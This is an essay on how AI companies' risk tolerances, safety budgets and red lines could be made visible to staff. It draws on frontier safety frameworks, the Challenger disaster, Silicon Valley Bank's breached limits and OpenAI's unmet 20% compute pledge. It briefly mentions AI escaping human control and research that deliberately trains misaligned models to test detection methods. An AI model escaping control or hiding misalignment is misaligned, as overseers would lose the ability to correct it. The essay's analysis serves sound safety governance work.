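# Making leadership risk tolerance and safety budgets visible within AI organisations

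## What risk tolerance, safety budgets and red lines are

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies. The leaders of these companies decide whether to start a large training run, whether to release the resulting model, and what protections to put around it. Many researchers worry that such models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or that a model could escape human control. Leaders who decide to go ahead therefore accept some level of risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Their example is a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon.

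Since 2023, some companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which these risks would become intolerable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve published frameworks.

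Employees build the models, run the tests and write the safeguards, so they have good reason to ask how much risk their leaders accept, what those leaders spend to reduce it, and what those leaders will never do. Knowing the answer to one of these questions doesn't help much with the others.

### Tolerance, budget and red line

Risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that an organisation's leaders will accept, whether they state it or show it through their actions. Risk appetite is how much risk a person or group is willing to take to reach a goal. Usage varies widely between standards and industries, but the distinction is useful inside a company because an engineer and a chief executive can have very different appetites, while the company acts on a single tolerance when it releases a model.

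A safety budget is the compute, staff, money and time that a company sets aside for safety work. Compute is the processing capacity it uses to train, study and run its models, and safety researchers compete with other teams for it. A red line is an action or outcome the company says it will not permit, such as releasing a model with a certain ability before certain safeguards are in place.

A company's risk tolerance, safety budget and red lines can easily vary independently. A company can spend heavily on safety research and still run large risks because its leaders think the benefits justify them, while one with weak models can run little risk despite spending almost nothing. A red line covers only the cases it names, so a company can respect all its red lines while the risk from everything else rises.

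British nuclear regulation shows how risk tolerance, safety budgets and red lines can fit together. Koessler and colleagues cite its limits for the risk that a plant kills a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, many industries use a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires the operator to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The upper limit works as a red line, ALARP determines how much the operator must spend, and the lower limit marks where that duty ends. Critics find ALARP vague, but workers at the plant know the two limits.

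### How a company has a tolerance without stating one

Most AI companies have published no such numbers, but they still have risk tolerances. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain why by relating three quantities, any two of which determine the third. These are the risk tolerance, a threshold on what the model can do, and a threshold on how well the safeguards work. They measure what the model can do with a "key risk indicator", such as a score on a set of dangerous tasks, and how well the safeguards work with a "key control indicator", such as the share of harmful requests they stop.

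Campos and colleagues would like leaders to choose the risk tolerance and engineers to work out from it how strong the safeguards must be at each level of model ability. A company can also set its tolerance implicitly, because releasing a model of known ability behind safeguards of known strength means accepting whatever risk remains. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers currently define their tolerance this way, and most outsiders cannot tell what it is.

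As an invented example, suppose a model can give real help with making a pathogen, and 1,000 people a year will seriously try to get that help. The company's filters stop 99% of them, and each of the ten who get through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty attack. The remaining risk is about 1 in 1,000 a year. If the leaders know these figures and release the model, their tolerance is at least 1 in 1,000 a year, whatever they have written down. If they hold the model back because of this risk, their tolerance is lower. An employee who could see the estimates behind several such decisions could work out a fairly narrow range for the company's tolerance.

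Two managers in this company might both be told to "keep risk acceptable". One takes that to mean no more than 1 in 100 a year. The estimate is a tenth of her limit, so she approves the release. The other takes it to mean no more than 1 in 10,000. The estimate is ten times his limit, so he blocks the release until the filters stop 99.9% of attempts. Both accept every figure in the risk estimate and are following the instruction. Further tests of the model will not settle their disagreement unless the results move the estimate past one of the two limits.

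Their readings also imply different safety budgets. The first manager would be satisfied with filters that stop 90% of attempts, while the second needs filters that stop 99.9%. That could easily be the difference between a few weeks of work and a research programme.

The instruction is close to the wording that Anthropic and OpenAI use in the framework texts METR collects. Anthropic refers to reducing risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI refers to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it.

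In real cases, nobody knows how many people will try or how likely they are to succeed, which makes an unstated tolerance more of a problem. A colleague who objects to a release may think the risk is higher than her managers do, or she may agree about the risk and want a stricter limit. Without a stated limit, it is hard to tell which. Better evidence can resolve a dispute over the size of the risk, but a dispute over the limit needs a decision from someone with authority.

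Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards to choose from for the most serious risks. The strength of the safeguards is therefore more or less fixed, and leaders can mainly vary how capable a model they build. For those risks, the capability of the models they go on to train and release is probably the best clue to the leaders' tolerance.

### The aviation standard

Campos and colleagues contrast this with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flight). The regulator chose this figure, not manufacturers or airlines. Campos and colleagues think regulators should also set the tolerance for AI, through a democratically legitimate process. Until then, they think developers should state their own tolerance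 and consult the public about it.

For AI, they would eventually like to express risk tolerance as a product of probability and severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. In the meantime, they suggest describing a harmful scenario in words and attaching a probability to it. Their example is at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

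The comparison has limits, because aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights and accidents, whereas frontier AI has little incident data. There is also no standard number for AI companies to copy. Koessler and colleagues report that, across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The form of the FAA rule does carry over. It specifies an event, a probability and a unit of exposure, and the regulator fixed all three before anyone assessed a particular aircraft. Koessler and colleagues emphasise this order because a company that sees the risk estimate first has a strong incentive to decide that it is acceptable.

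### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The FAA rule is what Koessler and colleagues call a risk threshold, a limit defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. An AI version might cap how many percentage points a system can add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Microsoft, for example, rates a model as high-risk if it gives a moderately skilled person meaningful help with developing and delivering a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

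The main attraction of capability thresholds is that a company can check them by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. To estimate risk, it would also need to know how many people want to cause harm, how competent they are, and how well society could defend itself. Governments hold much of that information as intelligence. Setting a risk threshold also requires weighing lives against benefits and deciding how cautious to be under deep uncertainty. A capability threshold lets a company postpone these value judgements, or at least make them without saying so.

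The drawback of capability thresholds is that capability is only a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether companies' thresholds keep risk to an acceptable level, because companies had mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too lax or too strict, since a capability may matter little if the people who would misuse it never get access to the model. It can also misdirect the safety budget. If the threshold for cyber capabilities sits at a much lower level of risk than the one for biology, the company will overspend on cyber.

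Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They do not want a risk estimate alone to decide a release, because the estimates are too unreliable and a firm limit would tempt a company to produce a low estimate that only looks rigorous. This seems right for now, but the approach still requires leaders to write down the level of risk they accept, as a number, because the capability thresholds are meant to keep risk below it.

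The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates "enabling capability thresholds", the abilities that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, from "acceptable training or deployment thresholds", which determine whether the company may proceed once the safeguards are in place. An employee with access to the test results can check whether a model has crossed an enabling threshold, but to judge whether the company may then proceed, she also needs to know how much risk its leaders accept.

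### What twelve companies have published

The most detailed study of how much companies disclose is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. It scored the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, under four equally weighted headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with quotations and reasons. One of two researchers scored each criterion first, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Firm commitments earned higher scores than phrases like "we may consider".

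The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Companies scored worse on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies describe the harm they want to avoid. xAI names more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But no company pairs a severity with a probability, so readers can't tell how large a chance of these harms it would accept. No company documents how it arrives at a tolerance, either.

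Red lines look firmer in METR's survey than in Stelling and colleagues'. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues asked how binding such conditions were, and no company scored above 50%. xAI, for instance, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Companies can also change their red lines. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when it revised its policy in February 2026, though it published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues' scores apply to the version before that revision.

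There are two reasons to treat the percentages with caution. SaferAI took its criteria from Campos and colleagues, who also work there, so a low score measures distance from SaferAI's own standard, which Stelling and colleagues themselves call aspirational. They also scored only what the frameworks contain. A company may have a precise internal tolerance that it doesn't publish, or it may ignore the commitments it does publish, and employees are better placed than outside researchers to find out which. But the basic finding does not depend on SaferAI's scoring. In a November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also listed the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk among the current limitations of these frameworks.

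Perhaps nobody yet knows how to do this part well. A company that combined the best practices of all companies would score 75% on governance, which suggests that good practices exist and companies haven't adopted them. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the heading that includes risk tolerance.

### Marginal risk and its baselines

Even a company that stated a number would have to say what the number is relative to. Developers increasingly assess marginal risk, the difference a model makes to risk compared with some baseline, rather than total risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this a sensible approach in general, and marginal risk is usually easier to measure. The problem is that developers use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026)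 found that these include human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model and competitors' models.

The baseline for a risk limit can matter more than the limit's size. Suppose a company allows each new model to add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of the previous model. After ten releases, the total increase is about 1 in 100, though no single decision broke the rule. Ziosi and colleagues compare this kind of unnoticed rise to a boiling frog. One remedy is a risk budget, which sets the total risk allowed over a period and is partly used up by each risky decision.

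Measuring risk against competitors adds a further problem, because the baseline then depends on what other companies do. Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Google DeepMind added such a provision in the third version of its framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. Meta's strictest threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The argument for such clauses is that a company that keeps a fixed standard when its rivals don't will fall behind without making anyone much safer. The opposing danger, described by Koessler and colleagues, is that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

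Two managers who agreed on a limit of 1 in 10,000 could therefore still disagree about releasing the pathogen model. If a rival already offers the same help behind weaker filters, a manager who measures the added risk against the rival's model will put it near zero and approve the release. A manager who measures it against a world without such models will count the full 1 in 1,000 and refuse.

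## The Space Shuttle and Silicon Valley Bank: risk limits that did not hold

The two managers in the pathogen example accepted the same risk estimate but disagreed about the limit. At NASA, managers and engineers disagreed about the estimate itself, by a factor of about a thousand, and had not resolved the disagreement when a Shuttle accident killed seven people in 1986. Silicon Valley Bank had written limits on its interest-rate risk, but it broke them more than a year before it collapsed in March 2023.

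### What NASA's managers and engineers believed

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, and hot gas from the joint burned a hole in the main fuel tank. Former Secretary of State William Rogers led the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The physicist Richard Feynman was a member and wrote his own appendix to its report.

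Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations at NASA, gave a different official figure of 1 in 10,000. That is still a hundred times lower than the engineers' estimate.

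Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, based his estimate on nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. Careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but he thought 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach with current technology. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

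In a February 1985 document about missions that would carry a plutonium power supply, NASA officials had argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply to the shuttle, because with a crew on board the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials added that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement, while unmanned programmes used numerical probabilities. Feynman pointed out that they were appealing to the history of crewed flight while refusing to learn from the history of rockets. He also questioned why, if engineering judgement was the standard, the engineers judged the risk to be so much higher than the managers did.

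This distrust of numbers was widespread at NASA. *The Challenger Disaster* (IEEE Spectrum, 1989) quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything", and names NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis as one of the causes of the accident.

The managers had one kind of evidence, the 24 shuttle flights that had come back safely, but it was weak. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%, so the run could hardly distinguish the engineers' figure from the managers'. Even at a risk of 1 in 10, such a run would happen about 8% of the time.

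### Four slips of paper

At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, Ullian told Feynman and a working group from the commission about his disagreement with senior officials. Feynman wanted to know whether the gap existed only for the boosters, so he asked the Marshall staff for a meeting about the main engines with engineers and no managers. The next morning, both engineers and managers were there, with a thick book of slides prepared overnight.

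Feynman (1987) recalled in a lecture that, after two hours of slides, he asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. A middle manager named Lovingood said of course not, because he had trained as an engineer himself. Feynman then asked each person to write down the probability that an engine failure would cause a flight to fail.

All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote that the figure could not be quantified, and listed the studies, checks and experience that NASA used to determine reliability. Feynman replied that this explained how Lovingood had reached his confidence but not what it was. Lovingood then said 100%, then 100% "minus epsilon" (mathematical shorthand for a tiny amount), and, when Feynman asked what epsilon was, 1 in 100,000. Lovingood had said a few minutes earlier that there was no difference, but his figure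 was 500 times lower than the engineers'.

The exercise worked because everyone answered the same narrow question in writing before hearing anyone else's answer. In an ordinary meeting, the engineers might have deferred to their manager, and Lovingood's first answer would probably have passed without comment because it sounds responsible and contains no number that anyone could dispute.

Four people are a small sample, and Feynman asked them only weeks after the disaster, when the engineers may have been more pessimistic than usual. His appendix has a broader set of estimates for engine failure, which vary among engineers as well as between engineers and management. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000 and the engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. But engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in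 100 was reasonable.

Feynman made his own rough estimate of the engine risk. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that meant at least one surprise for every 500 times an engine flew. Each shuttle had three engines, but it could survive some failures. He concluded that nobody could justify putting the risk from unknown problems alone below 1 in 500 per mission. Known but unsolved problems added to that risk.

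### Why the engineers' view didn't reach the top

Some of NASA's leaders had heard the higher estimate before the accident. Ullian had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges so that ground control could destroy it if it was falling onto a city. He argued for them because he put the risk at about 1 in 100. Senior officials replied that the shuttle was so safe that it would never fall onto a city, and put the risk at 1 in 100,000. They seem to have treated this as an argument about one piece of equipment, when they should have noticed that their own safety officer thought the shuttle a thousand times more dangerous than they did.

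Engineers wrote letters about the O-rings with phrases like "RED ALERT", but the warnings did not reach senior officials, who later told the commission that they had known nothing about the problem. Feynman had learned of the scorched seals in a single briefing at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, before his first commission meeting. He found that staff raised the problem only at the flight readiness review, when NASA was deciding whether to launch and had many other things to consider. Between flights, nobody discussed whether the problem was getting better.

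A year before the accident, a NASA budget analyst named Cook also warned his superior that engineers knew something was wrong with the seals and that fixing them might be expensive. He recommended that NASA prepare to find the money. An employee who could see only the shuttle's approved budget would not have known that the engineers expected this cost.

On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, objected directly. They advised against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and the temperature for this flight was 29°F. Officials at Marshall called the advice appalling and told the company to reconsider. Lund, a Thiokol manager, changed his mind after someone told him to put on his "management hat" instead of his engineering hat, but the engineers remained opposed.

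Feynman was unsure why the managers claimed the shuttle was so reliable. In the appendix he suggested that they might have exaggerated its reliability to secure government funds, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In the lecture he combined the two explanations, suggesting that NASA's leaders had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that could fly often and preferred not to hear about difficulties that would make those promises dishonest. He called this only a theory and said that many people had told him it was wrong.

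### How the written criteria moved

NASA also had written engineering standards that were much stricter than the managers' optimism would suggest, but staff and officials kept reinterpreting them so that flights could go ahead.

The best-known example is the O-rings, which were not designed to erode at all. When hot gas eroded one a third of the way through its radius, officials claimed a "safety factor of three", because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor left, even though it hasn't collapsed, because the beam should not have cracked.

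The rule for turbine blades in the main engines changed more gradually. NASA began with a Federal Aviation Administration practice under which two sample engines each had to run without failing for twice the running time being certified. NASA then applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines. When blades in one fuel pump began to crack, NASA limited them to 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which the earliest of those cracks had appeared, and so dropped the factor of two. Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

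An employee who checked the engine against the current rule would have found that it complied. To see the problem, she would have needed the earlier versions of the rule and the reasons for each change. NASA kept a history of waivers and deviations, and records of the arguments used at each readiness review. Feynman relied largely on these to reconstruct what had happened.

Other parts of NASA worked differently. For the shuttle's flight software, a separate group tested each finished product as if it were a hostile customer, and treated any error as serious. The group had found only about six errors in the history of the programme. Feynman thought that engineers and managers communicated well there and did not loosen their criteria. Management had recently suggested cutting these tests because they were expensive and seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. Feynman urged NASA to refuse.

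### NASA's later estimates for the early flights

NASA eventually built a detailed model of the shuttle's risks, drawing on three decades of flights and the loss of a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Analysts could use it to estimate the risk of each earlier flight. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12. A newspaper account of a NASA study, reposted on the space-history site collectSPACE, gives slightly higher figures: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s.

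| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle per flight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, from engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| NASA managers, before the *Challenger* accident | 1 in 100,000 | Feynman |
| Working engineers, same period | about 1 in 100 | Feynman |
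| Study for NASA just after the accident | 1 in 78 | Los Angeles Times |
| NASA in hindsight, flights 1 to 9 | 1 in 9 | collectSPACE |
| NASA in hindsight, flights 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 | collectSPACE |

If the later figures are right, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten, and the managers by a factor of about ten thousand. The later figures also come from a model, whose builders knew which parts had failed. But they are hard to dismiss, and they are a reason not to treat staff estimates as the truth.

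Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a detailed risk assessment just before the 25th flight would have found only about a fifth of the actual risk. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, the kind of damage that later destroyed *Columbia*. They underestimated how much these problems mattered, largely because earlier flights had succeeded. Benjamin and colleagues therefore want a margin between the calculated risk and the acceptable limit, like the margins engineers already keep for cost and weight.

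Successful flights had not made the shuttle much safer, either. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The large improvements came after the accidents, when the causes were obvious. The managers' confidence therefore rested mainly on a growing record of successful flights that had done little to reduce the danger.

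### How a bank is supposed to set its limits

Banks have a more formal system for deciding how much risk to take. The standard guidance is *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that works on financial regulation. The board wrote the principles mainly for banks and insurers large enough to endanger the wider financial system, though supervisors can apply them to smaller ones.

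The central document is a risk appetite statement, a written record of how much risk of each type the institution will accept in pursuit of its business plan. Despite its name, it sets a risk tolerance, because it must give a maximum for each important risk. The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft it, and the board of directors approves it. The Financial Stability Board observes that directors who approve the statement tend to understand it better than directors who merely "receive" or "note" it, and it tells supervisors to check board minutes for signs that the board approved it without scrutiny. The statement should also include the main assumptions behind the business plan, so that people can later check whether those assumptions still hold.

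Executives then divide the total into numerical limits for each part of the business. In an invented example, a bank's directors decide that a sudden two-point rise in interest rates must not cost the bank more than 15% of its value. The executives allow the bond team to account for 10 points of that loss and the mortgage business for 5. If the bond team later wants 12, either the mortgage business must come down to 3 or the executives must ask the directors for a higher total. Each team knows its own limit, and nobody can raise one without someone else noticing.

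The Financial Stability Board wants these limits to be measurable, regularly monitored and not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". It also says an institution should not base them strictly on what its peers do. By contrast, some AI companies' frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival has released a similar model.

When a team exceeds its limit, its manager must promptly tell the chief risk officer and senior management. If the breach could push the whole institution past its risk appetite, the chief risk officer must also tell the chief executive and the directors. The chief executive must have a policy for notifying the supervisor of serious breaches, and the directors are responsible for making sure that someone acts on breaches.

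The principles also call for institutions and supervisors to compare the risk appetite set at the top with the views of staff lower down, using employee surveys, independent reviews and internal reporting. Feynman's slips of paper were a crude version of this check that NASA could have run at any time.

### Silicon Valley Bank's breach

Silicon Valley Bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits and had a highly concentrated business. The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank and one of the bank's supervisors, called the collapse "a textbook case of mismanagement" in the letter introducing its review. Senior leaders had failed to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risk (the risk of not having enough cash when depositors want it), and the directors had failed to hold them accountable. The Federal Reserve also blamed its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

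One of the bank's limits concerned economic value of equity, which is roughly the current value of a bank's assets minus the current value of its debts and deposits. When interest rates rise, an old bond with a low fixed rate loses value because investors can get a better return elsewhere. A bank that holds many long-term bonds can lose much of its value on paper without selling anything. The bank calculates how far its economic value would fall if rates rose by a given amount, and compares the result with its limit.

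According to *Additional Topics*, part of the Federal Reserve's review, an internal supervisory report for the last quarter of 2021 showed that the bank's parent company was in breach of its own limits on economic value of equity. In June 2022, after rates had begun to rise, a special report listed the company among the banks with the highest unrealised losses on securities relative to core capital, and it was larger than any bank ranked above it. Further reports in the second half of 2022 warned about interest-rate risk and, increasingly, liquidity across the banks the Federal Reserve supervised.

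These warnings did not lead to strong enough action. The review, as quoted by the American broadcaster PBS, found that the Federal Reserve had not appreciated how serious the bank's governance and risk management deficiencies were, so the bank "remained well-rated".

A limit of this kind is also only as reliable as the model used to measure the risk, which has to assume how long depositors will keep their money in the bank. Take an invented bank with $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity, and suppose a rise in rates cuts the value of the bonds by $10 billion. If the bank assumes that depositors can leave at any moment, the measured loss is $10 billion, which is all of its equity. If it assumes that they will stay for years at low interest, the deposits become more valuable to it as rates rise, perhaps by $7 billion, and the measured loss is only $3 billion.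 An employee who wants to know whether the bank is within its limit therefore needs to see that assumption, and to know who last changed it and why. The Financial Stability Board makes the chief risk officer responsible for the integrity of such measurements and asks internal auditors to check them.

### Why the two failures need different remedies

NASA's main problem was that its leaders never seriously compared their own risk estimate with their engineers'. Silicon Valley Bank had a written limit and a measurement showing it had gone over, but neither its leaders nor its supervisors enforced the limit well enough to prevent the collapse.

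A bank-style limit would not have saved *Challenger* by itself. Suppose NASA had promised never to launch if the chance of losing the shuttle was above 1 in 1,000. Every flight would have been within that limit by the managers' estimate, which was a hundred times lower, and over it by the engineers' estimate, which was ten times higher. NASA would have had to decide whose estimate to use before the limit could stop a launch.

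A staff survey would not have done much for Silicon Valley Bank either, because the figures already showed that the bank had breached its own limit. The bank needed a rule requiring it to act automatically after a breach, for example by selling or hedging bonds until the measure was back within the limit, and a board or supervisor willing to enforce that rule.

The NASA case also shows that leaders' risk tolerance can be hard to infer from their decisions. The managers launched while saying that the risk was 1 in 100,000. If they believed this, the launch shows that they would accept that level of risk, but it does not show whether they would have accepted 1 in 100. The engineers could not tell whether their managers had disbelieved the warning or had believed it and decided to fly anyway, and each possibility calls for a quite different objection.

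### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An AI company could easily repeat Feynman's exercise, and some methods of internal forecasting and audit resemble it, but the company would have much less to check the answers against. Ullian could count 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman had 250,000 seconds of engine running time and could trace cracked blades and scorched seals from flight to flight. A bank can look up the market price of its bonds and calculate how a rise in rates would affect them. An AI company has no past AI catastrophes to count and no market price for its exposure. If its staff put the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1 in 100 and its leaders put it at 1 in 10,000, nobody could use past data to settle the disagreement.

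The shuttle engineers had a record of past failures and were still wrong by a factor of about ten. Estimates from AI staff could be further off, in either direction. Part of any gap might also come from how people interpret the question. Everyone at Marshall knew what it meant for an engine failure to end a flight, but "catastrophe" could mean a serious cyberattack to one employee and human extinction to another. To get useful answers, a company would have to ask a much narrower question, such as whether a particular safeguard will fail in the next six months.

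The lesson from Silicon Valley Bank probably carries over better. The Financial Stability Board asks institutions to set limits even for risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputational damage, and those limits can be checked through qualitative assessment. Capability thresholds are the nearest equivalent at AI companies. An employee who can see the test results and the original wording of the company's promise can tell that a model has crossed a threshold and that the promised safeguards are missing, even if she doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe.

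## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute for safety

A safety budget should be easier for staff to check than a risk estimate. A risk estimate can't be based on a count of past AI catastrophes, but a company knows how many chips it has and which teams are using them. In July 2023, OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its compute for safety. Less than a year later, the team that expected to receive the compute no longer existed, and its members had never learned exactly what the 20% meant.

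### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise when it launched a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The team was to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might even cause human extinction. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever aimed to solve the main technical problems in four years.

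The team's plan depended on compute. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, check that it was safe to rely on, and then run it on a vast scale. The checks would include deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them.

For the work of aligning superintelligence, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike shortened this on Twitter, where he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

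The full wording is ambiguous. "Secured to date" might cover only the chips running in July 2023, or also chips that OpenAI had ordered for later delivery. "Over the next four years" could describe a yearly rate or a total spread across the period.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. The announcement first tied the 20% to the new Superalignment team's effort. OpenAI later called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many other teams to contribute, so the promise was not strictly limited to that team. But it did not cover everything OpenAI called safety, because OpenAI described its work on the safety of ChatGPT, and on misuse, bias and disinformation, as separate from the new effort.

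Leike and Sutskever defined success for the research as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. They gave no comparable test for whether OpenAI had delivered the compute. Newspapers simplified the promise further, and a South China Morning Post headline described it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

### Refused requests

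*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune magazine, is the fullest account of what happened next. It draws on about six people who knew the team's work, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

They said OpenAI gave the team a share of its ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects. OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

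The team did publish some research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The same person said OpenAI never gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or "1% or 2%" for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The "1% or 2%" figure was an example of a possible schedule, not an estimate of what the team received. Kahn gives no measured share.

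His sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that it got worse after November 2023, when the board, which included Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the start. The first account suggests that the promise suffered because Sutskever was no longer there to defend it, while the second suggests that leaders never budgeted for it.

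All of these people spoke anonymously, and several may have been unhappy about the loss of their team. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Still, the sources agreed on the central point, and Leike said publicly that his team had been short of compute. Some sources wanted anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the vested equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was removing it.

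Sutskever's own distrust of Altman became public later. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the New Yorker described memos by Sutskever and other staff as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The allegations can't show how much compute the safety team received, but they help explain why some staff would have wanted more than Altman's word for it.

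### Leike's resignation and the end of the team

Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned in the same week. On 17 May, Leike explained his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and found it harder and harder to do its research. He ended by urging the colleagues he was leaving to act with appropriate gravity, and said he believed they could "ship" the cultural change OpenAI needed (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

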